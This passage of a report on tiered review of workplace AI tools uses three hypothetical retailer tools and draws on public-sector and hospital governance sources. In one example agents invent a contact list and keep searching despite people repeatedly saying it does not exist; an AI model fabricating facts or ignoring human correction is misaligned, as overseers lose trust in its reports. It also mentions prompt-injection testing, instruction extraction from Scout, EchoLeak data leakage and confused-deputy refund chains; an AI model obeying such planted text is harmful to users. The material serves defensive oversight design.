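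The largest disagreement is over Tool B. The formula puts it in the lowest level, mostly because it can only read, and ARC puts it in the highest because of its memory and autonomy. Neither level reflects its main risk, which is the false claims it doesn't flag. Removing its 90-day memory and having someone supervise it every night would lower its ARC level but wouldn't catch any more false claims.

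The boundaries are design choices. Canada divides its scale into quarters, *Recursive Governance* uses 40% and 75% of the maximum, and *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* calls its threshold of 2.5 provisional. None of the three bases its boundaries on data about which systems later caused harm. The retailer could set its own by choosing 20 tools it knows well, asking experienced staff how much review each one needed, and adjusting the boundaries until the scores mostly match the staff's answers.

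### Whether the scores predict harm

A useful score should give similar results when different people apply it, and tools with high scores should cause more harm than tools with low ones, at least before safeguards. There is some evidence on whether scores are consistent, but very little on whether they predict harm.

In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors rated the strength of AI security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same rating on 18 of 30 items and were within one level of each other on 29. They disagreed mostly when documents described a control but the assessors had no evidence to inspect that it was in place. This is another reason to score Tool A from its permission inventory and test results.

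Even the same person may give a different rating later. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) examined a widely used system for rating the severity of software flaws. When 59 people repeated their evaluations after nine months, 68% changed a severity rating. In the main survey, 85% of evaluators considered the system inconsistent, but 80% still found it useful. Software flaws are at least as well defined as the risks of an AI tool, so ratings of those risks may be no more stable.

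Small disagreements can have large effects under a worst-score rule. Tool A has three scores of 2 in ARC. If a reviewer has a 10% chance of raising each score to a 3, independently of the others, Tool A has a 27% chance of ending up in the highest level. If the scores are added instead, one extra point usually doesn't change the level unless the tool is close to a boundary.

There is little evidence that the AI scores predict harm. Liu and colleagues describe ARC's example scores as illustrative and acknowledge that scoring is subjective. Narayanan and Nagaraj tested their wider framework on 17 simulated agents. They examined how failures spread and whether monitoring detected changes in behaviour, but not whether agents with higher risk scores did more harm. According to the World Privacy Forum (2024), the Canadian team in charge of the Algorithmic Impact Assessment calls it a work in progress.

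The hospital study comes closest to a real test. Shebl and colleagues had two teams analyse how staff prescribed, gave and monitored two antibiotics, then compared the teams' ratings with three years of incident reports. The ratings did not correlate significantly with the reports for either severity or probability. The teams also failed to list nine of the 22 relevant incidents, seven of which were missed doses, the most common type of incident in the reports. Like the employees and AI checkers that overlook missing facts in a draft, the teams were worse at anticipating omissions than other errors.

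The study covered only two drugs and looked at hospital procedures, not AI. The incident reports are an imperfect standard too, because staff don't report every incident. But the study shows that a team of experts can follow a structured method and still miss the most common failure. A scoring rule can't correct for a risk that nobody listed.

An organisation can test the consistency of its method by having two reviewers score the same ten tools independently and then compare the levels. If each review takes half an hour, the test would take 10 hours of reviewers' time. Where the reviewers disagree, they can rewrite the question or add an example.

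Testing whether the levels predict incidents takes much longer. Suppose 5% of the 70 tools in the lowest level and 20% of the ten in the highest have an incident each year. The organisation would expect 3.5 incidents from the lowest level and two from the highest, too few to show whether the levels work. It would need several years of records, including near misses, and deeper reviews might themselves prevent incidents among the highest-risk tools. A quicker test is to score tools that have already caused trouble, using only what reviewers knew beforehand, and count how many would have got a light review.

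## What each level of review should require

The retailer's reviewer has put Tool A in the lowest risk level, Tool B in the middle and Tool C in the highest. If the levels get 4, 40 and 80 hours of reviewers' time, as in the earlier example, the retailer still has to decide how reviewers spend those hours, who can approve each tool, and what staff must keep doing once the tool is in use.

### What the lightest level still contains

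Canada's federal government sets out its requirements level by level. The April 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* included these:

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Outside experts** | None | At least one | At least one | At least two |
| **Human involvement** | System may decide alone | System may decide alone | A person makes the final decision | A person makes the final decision |
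| **Staff training** | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation, recurring courses and proof of completion |
| **Approver** | None | None | Department's top official | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

Many of the directive's requirements applied at every level. Level I added few of its own, even though a Level I system could make decisions without any human involvement. A department with a Level I system still had to publish an impact assessment, test the data and model for bias, check that the data were accurate, assess security risks, consult its lawyers, monitor the results and tell people how to challenge a decision. It was mainly exempt from the requirements for outside experts, training and senior approval.

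The government later proposed raising this minimum. Under the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), an assistant deputy minister would have to approve even a Level I system, and staff would need training in how to use and explain it. The Secretariat updated the directive in the summer of 2025, according to IAB Canada's *Policy Summer Reading List*, so an organisation copying the requirements should start from the current text.

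The Government of Canada notes that federal AI tools outside the directive must still follow rules on security, privacy and information management. Similarly, the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2026) accepts lighter human oversight of automated decisions for lower-risk uses, but expects organisations to define and document that oversight in every case and to support it with training and technical safeguards.

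*A practical framework for appropriate implementation and review of artificial intelligence (FAIR-AI)* (Wells, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a large US health system handles its lightest reviews. Each tool has a "business owner", who fills in a form about the problem the tool solves, its intended use, expected benefits, the worst that could happen and the evidence that it works. A reviewer goes through a short checklist for low-risk tools and does an in-depth review only if the answers show that one is needed. About half of the tools reviewed were low-risk. The retailer's share would probably be higher, since fewer of its tools could injure anyone.

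The health system exempts simple scoring systems and rule-based tools if users can reasonably judge the results themselves. This is much narrower than exempting every tool that only advises. A language model that summarises a patient's history wouldn't qualify.

### What the higher levels add

In Canada, the main addition above Level I is review by people who didn't build the system. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* recommends choosing experts from outside the department, and they must declare any conflicts of interest. They start by checking the answers that determined the system's level. If those answers need correcting, the experts pause until the department resolves the problem. This order makes sense because the later requirements depend on the level. At Level IV, the experts must produce at least two independent reports.

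Australia adds a written explanation of how safeguards reduce the risk. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Use case review and next steps* has the team list every risk it rated medium or high before new safeguards, describe what it has done about each, and explain how this changed the rating. For Tool C, an entry might explain that the risk of refund fraud fell from high to medium because the payment system rejects anything above a daily total. The governance body that reviews uses with high inherent risk could check that claim in minutes, but it could not check a statement as vague as "staff will monitor refunds".

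The UK Government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (September 2026) attaches requirements to individual risks. A team gives each risk an owner, scores its likelihood and impact, and compares the result with the amount of risk the department has agreed to accept. It then avoids, limits, transfers or accepts the risk. The toolkit also recommends planning how to respond if the harm occurs, which teams often overlook. A harmless tool needs little work because it has few risks to treat. The government also encourages departments to keep a central log of AI risks. In the retailer's log, wrong refunds would appear under both Tool A and Tool C, which might help someone notice the connection.

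Two proposals from medicine add requirements for the period after approval. *When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?* discusses a moderate-risk chatbot that would obtain patients' consent to surgery. The hospital's research ethics committee would have to approve it, and at first clinicians would evaluate every conversation. Later they might review only difficult conversations flagged by the chatbot, a clinician or the patient. That would save time, but nobody would look at a bad conversation that went unflagged, which is the same weakness Tool B has. Reviewing a random sample of the unflagged conversations would help.

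*Accountability for large language models in health care* applies a full set of requirements, which no hospital has tested, to an imagined chatbot that decides how urgently patients need care. Every foreseeable type of failure has a named owner. The hospital reviews performance monthly and sets thresholds in advance for suspending the chatbot. Setting them in advance helps because a department that has come to depend on a tool will find reasons to keep it running.

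### Dividing the work

PwC Singapore has the clearest published division of responsibilities, splitting those for its report-drafting application among the use case owner, the technology risk team, the developers and the specialists who use the drafts. According to IMDA, the developers also monitor changes to the underlying model and manage updates so that users don't have to.

The specialists have the hardest job, judging by the physicians who missed two-thirds of wrong drafts. None of the four parties is explicitly responsible for measuring how many errors the specialists miss. The retailer should assign that task to someone other than the specialists.

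In a smaller organisation, one person may do two of these jobs. But the person who wants the tool shouldn't also approve it, for the same reason that Canada prefers experts from outside the department.

### Approval points for actions

For a tool that can act, the requirements also have to specify which actions need a person's approval. Dayos sets a different rule for each of its three groups of IT requests:

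| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Proposes a solution and carries it out with the requester's agreement |
| 30% | Failed connections between systems, changes to the list of accounts | Finds the probable cause and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Security changes, changes to permissions, releases to live systems | Nothing |

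A designated reviewer audits a sample of the first group every two weeks, using a record of the agent's classification and confidence for each request. The requester isn't an independent check, since someone who asks for access they shouldn't have would readily confirm it. The groups also seem to overlap, because granting an access request normally changes someone's permissions. An organisation that copies this arrangement should define each group by what changes in the system, since the wording of a request may not reveal it.

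Bank of Singapore, part of the OCBC group, uses a system that drafts source-of-wealth memos but has no authority to make decisions. It starts only when a set workflow triggers it, and its agents perform narrow tasks such as extracting figures. People still check and approve its work after it assesses the income documents and again at the end. The first check seems especially useful, because a wrong salary is easier to notice next to the tax return than in a finished memo.

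These are the companies' own accounts, and they report few outcomes. Dayos replaced its old ticketing system in 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees, but it gives no error rate or audit results. It also sells the platform that the agent runs on. OCBC says it wants more consistent analysis and less manual work, but gives no figures showing whether it achieved them. PwC reports that the application drafts text in seconds, but not how long people then spend correcting it. The cases are examples of what companies require, but they don't show that the requirements prevent harm.

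IMDA recommends human approval for irreversible actions, high-stakes actions and unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users can add their own approval points, such as for purchases above a certain amount. Requests for approval should be short and make the risk clear. For a high-risk action, the organisation can also require the approver to write a reason, which is harder to do by reflex than clicking a button. If nobody is available to approve an action, the system should reject it by default.

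The organisation also has to decide how long an approval lasts. In Tencent's coding assistant CodeBuddy, permission to edit files expires at the end of the session, while permission to run a command can be permanent for a given project or command. Permanent permission spares engineers from approving the same routine command every day, but it means they review only the first use. CodeBuddy partly addresses this by requiring new approval when a command looks suspicious. Each payment should require its own approval.

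A person can also approve limits in advance. Terminal 3, a data privacy company, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director sets which employee records the agent can use, which expenses it can accept and the most it can transfer in total. The hardware blocks anything outside those limits. The director makes one careful decision a month, but an error within the limits can still go through.

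### A long review of a tool that searches and drafts

Duke Health, a hospital group in North Carolina, has published the dates and some of the findings of its long review of Scout, a tool that searches a patient's records, answers questions and drafts notes, with a citation for each claim. Scout doesn't diagnose or recommend treatment. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the security review ran from January until 3 April 2026. The compliance office and the committee that oversees clinical algorithms gave their confirmation on 27 April.

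The security testers tried and failed to get data about one patient while working in another's record. But they found that an earlier, standalone version of Scout relied solely on the hospital's main records system to control access to each patient's record. Unusual characters could make Scout reveal more of its instructions than intended. More than 500 users shared one access group, too many for the existing access review process, and the logs needed independent verification. A clinician reading Scout's answers probably wouldn't have noticed any of these problems.

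The security review didn't cover whether Scout's answers were correct. Clinicians tested that separately, and in April they found that Scout sometimes misread descriptions of drug doses when writing discharge summaries and added them up wrongly. The results looked plausible, so only people who knew how clinicians record doses could spot the error. The team then instructed Scout to copy doses word for word and not calculate them. No affected summary had reached a patient's chart. Because the fix is an instruction to a model, the error is less likely but still possible.

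In May, after all the approvals, the team found a rare fault that could in principle have let Scout answer without any supporting evidence. The team moved the check for evidence to the last step and added two automated tests that run before every new release. It also built an error-reporting form into Scout, because informal reports took too long to sort as use grew.

During the four-month wait for Scout, Duke gave a growing number of clinicians access through a research study that required consent and training. 867 people had used Scout before the general launch in July. Supervised early access could reduce the temptation to use unapproved tools, but it also meant that Scout was handling real patients' records before the security review had finished.

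Duke also increases its requirements as more people use a task. Clinicians can save an instruction, such as one for a discharge summary, and reuse it:

| Number of users | What the task needs |
|---|---|
| One | The user checks every output |
| Up to about 5 | More than 85% success on accuracy, completeness and relevance, in at least five patient cases |
| About 6 to 20 | Evaluation of at least 30 runs, including for safety, plus teaching material and central review |
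| Everyone eligible | Approval by the health system, then continuing automated checks |

By August 2026, staff had used 752 saved tasks, only two of which had completed the last stage. Limiting the most demanding checks to widely shared tasks saves a lot of work. But five cases is a weak test. A task has to succeed in all five to score above 85%, and one that fails for one patient in five would still succeed in all five about a third of the time. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has independently validated the thresholds.

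The arrangement also misses some repeated use. Saved tasks accounted for 19% of Scout's use, and another 26.5% came from instructions that staff reused for several patients but did not save as tasks. A clinician could repeat a faulty instruction hundreds of times without reaching the stage that requires an evaluation.

### Requirements for three levels

The retailer can combine these practices into one set of requirements. Each level in the table below includes everything in the level to its left. An asterisk marks a suggestion that goes beyond the sources. The other requirements come from the sources listed in the last column, and some are adapted.

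| | Light review (lowest level) | Full review (middle level) | Deep review (highest level) | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Owner** | One named person | No addition | A named person for each serious type of failure | Wells and colleagues; *Accountability for large language models in health care* |
| **Data check** | List what the tool reads and every way data can leave; remove unnecessary access | Privacy and legal staff check sensitive data and contracts* | Security specialists try to extract data | IMDA; Yeh and colleagues |
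| **Permission test** | Try every forbidden action; plant instructions if the tool reads outsiders' text* | Run whole tasks repeatedly, including unusual cases | Test connected tools together; restore a test record* | IMDA |
| **Accuracy test** | Specialists check 30 outputs | Plant 100 errors, including omissions* | Compare results with work done without the tool | Yeh and colleagues |
| **Approver** | The reviewer* | A senior manager outside the sponsoring department* | A governance body | Digital Transformation Agency |
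| **Approval points for actions** | None, because the tool can't act* | A person approves irreversible or unusual actions, unless limits in software keep the loss small* | The tool can't take the most dangerous actions | IMDA |
| **Monitoring** | A simple way to report errors; a second person checks a sample* | An audit every two weeks | A monthly review, with thresholds for suspension | Yeh and colleagues; IMDA; *Accountability for large language models in health care* |
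| **Reviewers' time** | 4 hours* | 40 hours* | 80 hours* | None |
| **Time until a decision** | One week* | One month* | Up to three months | Government of Canada |

Canada's guide suggests allowing one to three months for outside experts to review a system, and Duke's approvals took nearly four months. Both figures are calendar time rather than working hours. An 80-hour review can take three months if the reviewers are also working on ten other tools or spend weeks waiting for a vendor's answers. The deadlines in the table therefore depend on how many reviews an organisation runs at once.

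The light review fits into four hours only if the department does some of the work. The reviewer might spend half an hour on the form and inventory entry, two and a half hours on data and permissions, half an hour on the accuracy results, and half an hour considering what people will use the output for and writing the decision. The department's specialists would check the 30 outputs, which would take another two and a half hours at five minutes each.

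Testing 30 outputs is enough to reject a bad tool but not to prove that a tool is good. If all 30 are correct, the retailer can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 10%. A tool that gets 2% of drafts wrong has a 55% chance of passing with no errors. The light review therefore needs some monitoring afterwards, however well the first test goes.

### What to keep for assistive-only tools

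The review of an assistive-only tool can skip several items in the table. The tool needs no approval points for actions, and nobody has to test whether the organisation can reverse its changes, because it makes none. If its output has little influence on important decisions, a governance body does not need to review it either.

The permission test has to stay, because it is how the reviewer knows the tool is assistive-only. Without it, the retailer would have reviewed Tool B as a tool that can't act, even if its mail connector could send employees' expense claims to any address.

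The data check is just as necessary. EchoLeak showed that an outsider could get internal documents out of an assistant that had no permission to edit or send anything, and Duke's testers found access-control weaknesses in a tool that searches and drafts. A reviewer could shorten the check for a tool that reads only public web pages, but would still have to find out whether staff can paste confidential text into it.

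Organisations should keep the accuracy test, though they may be more tempted to drop it because an employee reads every draft anyway. The evidence on catch rates suggests that these readers can't be relied on to find errors. The dose errors in Scout's discharge summaries looked plausible, and a busy clinician could easily have missed them. Having specialists check 30 outputs for such errors before launch also takes much less work than having every user look for them in every draft.

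Each tool also needs an owner, an inventory entry and a way to report errors. Setting these up takes perhaps 15 minutes. If an employee notices that Tool A keeps quoting an old refund policy, the report has to reach someone with the authority to switch the tool off. Otherwise, the employee will probably correct the draft and move on, while colleagues send the same mistake to other customers.

Short training is worth keeping too, but it shouldn't count as a safeguard against errors. Duke's course takes about 11 minutes, enough to explain what a tool can read and where it tends to fail. The doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of training, and wrong advice still misled them.

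### The requirements for Tools A, B and C

**Tool A** gets the light review. The head of customer service becomes its owner. The developer restricts its access to orders and turns off outside images, and the reviewer confirms both changes. Experienced employees then check 30 drafts for past complaints against the order records and the refund policy. Approval requires staff to answer product safety complaints without a draft from Tool A.

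After launch, a second employee checks five sent replies each working day, which would take ten minutes at two minutes per reply. After 60 working days, the retailer will have checked 300 replies, the sample size in the earlier example. One wrong promise of a $20 refund wouldn't justify switching Tool A off, but several wrong replies with the same cause would.

**Tool B** gets the full review. Most of the 40 hours should go on finding out what it misses, because the reviewer already knows that it can't change anything. The finance team puts 100 invented false claims through a test copy, including duplicates, missing receipts and receipts with planted instructions, and a larger number of genuine claims. The chief operating officer approves the tool, because the head of finance is its sponsor.

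Tool B needs no approval points of its own, but the batch approval that follows it needs a safeguard. The finance team's morning check of 15 random unflagged claims should find about one false claim a month, so the retailer could stop approving claims in batches if the team finds four or more in a month. If Tool B kept working as expected, this would cause a false alarm in about 4% of months. If it stopped flagging false claims altogether, the team would have about an 87% chance of reaching the threshold within a month.

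**Tool C** needs only the full review if the retailer removes its access to account emails, sets the $4,000 daily limit on refunds and can restore old delivery addresses. These changes would save 40 hours of reviewers' time, which gives the department a good reason to accept them. The requirements for its actions could then be:

| Action | What Tool C may do |
|---|---|
| Refund of up to $200, within the daily limit | Pay it |
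| Third refund to the same customer in 30 days | Prepare it for an employee to approve |
| Refund of more than $200 | Pass the request to an employee |
| Change of delivery address | Make the change, while the order system keeps the old address |
| Change of account email | Nothing |
| Note about a complaint | Write it |

The request for approval should include the facts the employee needs to make the decision, such as "third refund this month, $180, parcel delivered four days ago, no photo of the damage". If the request arrives at night, the refund waits until morning.

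The standard audit every two weeks isn't frequent enough for Tool C. If somebody found a way to obtain false refunds, the retailer could lose $4,000 a day, or $56,000 in the 14 days between audits. An employee should check a sample of refunds every day, along with the sample of edited records.

IMDA also recommends introducing agents gradually. For the first month, the retailer could lower the limit for each refund to $50 and have employees decide larger requests without seeing what Tool C would have done. It could then compare their decisions with Tool C's and raise the limit if the decisions mostly match and the employees were right where the decisions differ.

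## Reviewing again when the tool or its use changes

The retailer approved Tool A because it couldn't send email and an employee would read every draft. Both facts can change without anyone filling in a new form, so the retailer has to decide which changes need another review and how it will find out about them.

### How a drafting tool comes to act

A tool's ability to act often comes from a vendor update. In April 2026, Microsoft announced that Copilot in Outlook was "moving from summarizing and editing messages to actively managing your inbox". Organisations in its Frontier preview programme, except those in the EU, got the new mode by default, without an administrator having to approve it. Copilot can also archive, move and delete emails, and Microsoft requires no confirmation for actions that affect five or fewer emails. The number of emails is a poor guide to risk, since deleting one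 customer's complaint can do more harm than marking fifty newsletters as read.

Copilot gained the ability to send email at about the same time. In *Copilot in Outlook*, Vargas (2026) described how preview users could draft and send an email without leaving the chat. Microsoft (2026) then planned to turn on both features in Copilot Chat by default for licensed desktop users.

A connector can also gain write access. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026), ChatGPT's connections to Google and Microsoft apps gained write actions on 13 March, such as creating documents and setting up meetings. On 8 April, the Outlook connection became able to send email from a shared mailbox, the kind many customer service departments use. OpenAI left the March actions off until an administrator enabled them. That gives an organisation a natural point for a new review, whereas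 a feature that is on by default may go unnoticed until an employee uses it. Somebody therefore has to read the vendor's many notices. OpenAI's release notes have entries for 19 days between 1 September and 26 October 2026.

The closest parallels to Tool A come from customer service software. In February 2026, Zendesk changed auto assist, which suggests replies and actions to staff, so that it could carry out selected actions without their approval. Administrators choose the actions, and Zendesk warns them of "some risk". Microsoft went further in September. Under the change described in *Dynamics 365 Customer Service -Resolve customer emails autonomously with AI* (2026), an administrator can choose, for each line of business, whether the software drafts replies for an employee or resolves customers' emails by itself. Microsoft's notice says "no action is required" because the change needs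 no installation work, but customers still need to review it.

In a related feature for resolving cases, Microsoft calls the two settings "Full" and "Require agent confirmation" ("agent" here means an employee). Under the strict definition, software like this was an acting system from the start.

A tool's use can also change while its software stays the same. Staff may stop reading the drafts, much as experienced users of Claude Code more often let it act without approval. Another program may start rejecting every expense claim that Tool B flags. People may begin to use a drafting aid for decisions. The Government of Canada's scope guide excludes a chatbot that directs clients to government websites but includes one that officers use to recommend a course of action, and a department could move from the first use to the second in an afternoon.

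### Which changes need a new review

When a Canadian department significantly modifies a system that makes or supports decisions about people, it has to complete a new impact assessment. The guide's examples of significant changes include upgrading the system's analytical capabilities, applying it to a different group of clients, and using it for another service, even a related one. Routine maintenance, security patches and minor retraining don't count.

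Moving an unchanged system to cloud hosting is also exempt from a new review. This exemption makes sense for rules about decisions, but the retailer shouldn't copy it. If another company starts hosting Tool A, customers' data leave by a new route, so the reviewer has to repeat the data check even though the other results still hold.

IMDA recommends reviewing a tool again after technical changes, changes in the business context, signs of worse performance, or new regulations. It would then sort changes by risk. A refined prompt might get a light review, while a model update or a change in autonomy might need a full one. A change that affects high-stakes decisions might require a new risk assessment immediately.

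Even small prompt changes deserve caution. Scout added up drug doses wrongly until Duke Health instructed it to copy them word for word. Anyone who deleted that instruction while tidying the prompt could bring the error back. Organisations should mark any instruction that serves as a safeguard and treat its removal as a significant change.

The table adapts both sets of advice to the retailer:

| What changes | Record it, but don't review again | Review again |
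|---|---|---|
| **Actions** | The vendor renames a read-only connector | A connector gains permission to write or send, even if nobody uses it yet |
| **Data** | The vendor patches the order database | Tool A can read payment details, or a new company hosts the model |
| **Users** | Three people join customer service | The human resources department starts using Tool A |
| **Use of the output** | Staff paste drafts into a new email program | Another program acts on Tool B's flags, or managers use them in appraisals |
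| **Human checking** | Staff edit fewer drafts for a week | Staff catch less than half of planted errors |
| **Model** | A new model passes the saved tests | A new model fails them, or comes with new software tools |
| **Rules** | A regulator corrects a typing error in its guidance | A new law covers the tool's use |

The reviewer can build on the earlier review by answering the two deciding questions again, which might take 15 minutes, and then repeating only the tests that the change could affect. If the tool moves to a higher level, it has to meet all of that level's requirements.

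The new feature should stay off in the meantime. Blocking all updates would be a mistake because they also contain security fixes. Since August 2026, OpenAI has let administrators turn off automatic updates to its desktop app, but organisations that do so have to install the fixes themselves, and OpenAI offers no extended support for old versions.

Organisations can also schedule reviews around changes they plan to make. GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, introduced coding assistants in October 2025 for its own developers only, and only on lower-risk systems. It barred the assistants from using Model Context Protocol servers, which connect agents to other software. During this phase it built central logging and tested a way to connect to approved servers. It then began to include developers at other agencies, with contractors to follow. Each expansion gives GovTech a deadline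 for having its controls ready. IMDA's case study does not include figures on incidents.

### When the vendor replaces the model

A new model can change every draft a tool writes, so it seems an obvious reason to review the tool again, but models change often enough to make this difficult. OpenAI's release notes show that it added, replaced or retired a model in some part of ChatGPT at least ten times between 19 February and 26 October 2026. When it retired GPT-5.1 on 11 March, existing conversations continued automatically on newer models.

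Suppose 20 of an organisation's 70 light-level tools were each affected by ten such changes a year. If every change triggered another four-hour review of each affected tool, reviewers would spend 10 × 20 × 4 = 800 hours on them, or 40% of their 2,000 hours. Most of those reviews would find no problems, and reviewers who keep finding none may start approving tools without checking them properly.

A model change should instead trigger a test, and a review only if the tool fails that test. The retailer has 30 past complaints that experienced employees used to check Tool A. It can run them through the tool again and have a program compare the outcome and the amount in each new draft with the approved answer. A person then reads only the drafts that differ, plus a few of the others in case something is missing. The tester should also repeat the planted instructions, since a new model may be easier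 to mislead.

The permission tests don't need repeating if the connectors and credentials are the same, because they don't depend on the model.

If each test takes 15 minutes of a reviewer's time, 200 tests take 50 hours. That is all the time the earlier three-level budget had left after spot-checks, so an organisation should plan for retesting from the start.

Suppose the retailer investigates whenever two or more of the 30 drafts are wrong:

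| True error rate with the new model | Chance that the test raises an alarm |
|---|---|
| 2% (no change) | 12% |
| 4% | 34% |
| 10% | 82% |

The test would usually catch a serious decline but would miss a doubling of the error rate about two times in three. The retailer still needs its daily check of replies that employees have already sent.

### Tools that feed each other

Two tools can each pass their reviews and still cause harm together. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend testing the whole system because agents that are safe individually may not be safe together. Tool A may be too simple to count as an agent by their definition, since it doesn't plan, act and observe in a loop, but its output can still mislead an agent that reads it.

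Suppose the retailer saves sent replies in the customer's record, and Tool C reads the record when it handles a refund request. If employees catch 60% of wrong replies, they miss 3.2 a day. If a quarter of those replies promise a refund, half of the customers who receive that promise claim the refund, and Tool C pays an average of $100 per claim, the retailer loses $40 a day, or $10,000 over 250 working days.

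Security specialists use the term "confused deputy" for a similar problem, in which a system without permission to take an action gets an authorized system to take it. Reid and colleagues recommend checking authority again at each privileged action. Tool C therefore shouldn't treat a sentence in a customer's record as proof that anyone approved a refund.

They also recommend structured handoffs, in which one tool passes information to the next in fixed fields. In their invented example, a chatbot sends a booking agent a plain-text request for a flight to Sydney that omits the departure airport and the class of ticket. The agent assumes the traveller is an executive from head office and books a business-class flight from the wrong city. With fixed fields, the agent would have found those two empty and asked for the missing details.

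For refunds, the form could have fields for the order number, the amount, the reason and the employee who approved it. The approver's name has to come from the login system, because a model could fill in that field too. A completed form also doesn't guarantee that the approved amount is right, so Tool C's limits still matter.

Having a second model check the first is weaker protection than it may seem. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. They also describe a public experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent created an empty file with a suitable name, which the agents then treated as evidence that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for the list, even though people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.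 A shared folder can therefore link tools that nobody meant to connect.

Reid and colleagues' 2026 consultations with industry representatives suggest that companies rarely connect their agents on purpose, but vendors are making it easier. ServiceNow's *Email response AI agent* (2026) has a setting, off by default, that lets other companies' AI agents use it. Turning on that setting should trigger a review even though the email agent stays the same.

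An organisation with 100 tools has 4,950 possible pairs and can't test them all. The inventory records where each tool's output goes, which should reduce these to a handful. Reviewers can then review each connected group at or above the level set for its riskiest tool, and plant errors where one tool passes work to the next. For the retailer, that means putting a false promise in a test customer's record and checking whether Tool C pays.

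### Tool A from January to September

Suppose Tool A changes like this during its first year:

| Month | What happens | Correct level |
|---|---|---|
| January | The retailer approves Tool A for drafting | Lowest |
| March | The vendor replaces the model, and Tool A passes the saved tests | Lowest |
| April | The vendor adds a "send" button, and an administrator lets Tool A send email | Highest, or middle with a limit on recipients |
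| June | Staff send 95% of drafts unedited and catch only 20% of planted errors | As in April |
| September | A manager turns on automatic sending for complaints about late parcels | Highest |

Tool A's level should have changed in April, when it gained the ability to send replies, even though an employee still clicked the button for each one. If Tool A can write to any address, it could leak a customer's details, so it belongs in the highest level. The retailer could keep it in the middle level by configuring the mail server to accept only replies to the address on the customer's account. If the retailer waited until September to review it again, Tool A would have spent five months in the wrong level.

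In June, Tool A's permissions haven't changed, but the human safeguard has mostly gone. At 400 drafts a day and a 2% error rate, the number of wrong replies that reach customers has doubled from 3.2 to 6.4 a day, even though a person still nominally approves every reply. Automatic sending then adds less than one more a day. If it covers half the replies, and those are wrong as often as the rest, all four of their errors reach customers, along with 3.2 of the four in the other half, for a total of 7.2.

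The retailer could have noticed this from its logs. Zendesk's *Release notes through 2026-04-10* (2026) announced that the event log for each customer request would show when staff edit a suggested reply. If staff leave a high share of drafts unedited, the company should test whether they catch planted errors before it decides on a new review.

The September change also breaks a condition of the original approval, which was that employees answer product safety complaints without a draft. That worked because employees chose when to ask for a draft, but now software has to recognise those complaints. A customer might write that a parcel is late and that the last heater from the retailer caught fire, and receive only an apology for the delay. Because someone could be hurt, Tool A belongs in the highest level. The retailer could avoid the deep review by automatically sending only a fixed acknowledgement,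 written by a person, and leaving the real answer to an employee.

### Measuring whether the review process works

Triggers only work when somebody notices the change, so an organisation also needs to audit tools that appear not to have changed. Suppose it randomly picks 35 of its 70 tools at the light review level. Someone other than the original reviewer spends two hours on each, checking its current settings and how people use its output, and finds that three belong at a higher level.

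That is 8.6% of the sample, which gives a rough estimate of how often the process puts tools in too low a level. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 22%. The best guess for the 35 unaudited tools is three more mistakes, but there could be none or as many as ten.

The organisation should start with the three tools it found. It should remove the permissions or stop the uses that put them in a higher level, check the logs for harm, and carry out the reviews that were missed. If all three tools need the full review, the reviews will take another 108 hours.

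The organisation should then find out what went wrong. Suppose two of the tools had gained a write connector after approval, and managers had begun using the third, a summariser, to choose whom to promote. Checking the other 35 tools for new write permissions might take ten minutes each, or about six hours in total. Finding changes in use takes longer because they don't appear in any settings. Spending half an hour with the users of each tool would take 17.5 hours. Together, the two checks would take about a third of the 70 hours needed for a complete audit of those 35 tools.

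If the targeted checks find more mistakes, or if one of the original three belonged in the highest level, the organisation should audit the rest in full. It shouldn't give all 70 tools a 40-hour review, which would take another 2,520 hours. If next year's audit finds one mistake in 35 instead of three, the organisation should be careful about calling that a success, because the difference could easily be luck.

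Reid and colleagues suggest testing human overseers with planted failures, and the same method works on reviewers. A colleague could submit a form for a test tool that is described as "only drafting" but has a connector that can send. If the reviewer approves it as assistive-only, the organisation has found a weakness in its review process without putting any customer at risk.

Audits of the inventory can't find tools that aren't in it. The organisation can search expense records and login records for unregistered tools and compare the results. If one search finds 12, the other finds 15, and six appear in both, a standard estimate of the total is 12 × 15 ÷ 6 = 30. The searches found 21 different tools, so about nine have yet to be found. The estimate assumes that the two searches are independent, and it leaves out free chatbots on personal phones, which appear in neither record. If the count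 rises from year to year, the reason may just be a more thorough search.

The organisation should measure time to decision from the day a department submits the form, including time spent waiting for answers. It should report the slowest tenth of requests at each level as well as the median, because the median can be three days even when seven light-level requests have waited two months. It should also count abandoned requests. It should read these figures alongside the audit results, since a process that approved every request without checking it would also be fast.

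The organisation should also count incidents by level, though reliable comparisons take years. It can learn more quickly by checking whether each tool involved in an incident was assigned the right level when it was approved and whether it had changed since. If four of five incidents involved tools that had changed after a sound first review, longer first reviews wouldn't have prevented those four, and the organisation should spend the time finding changes sooner.
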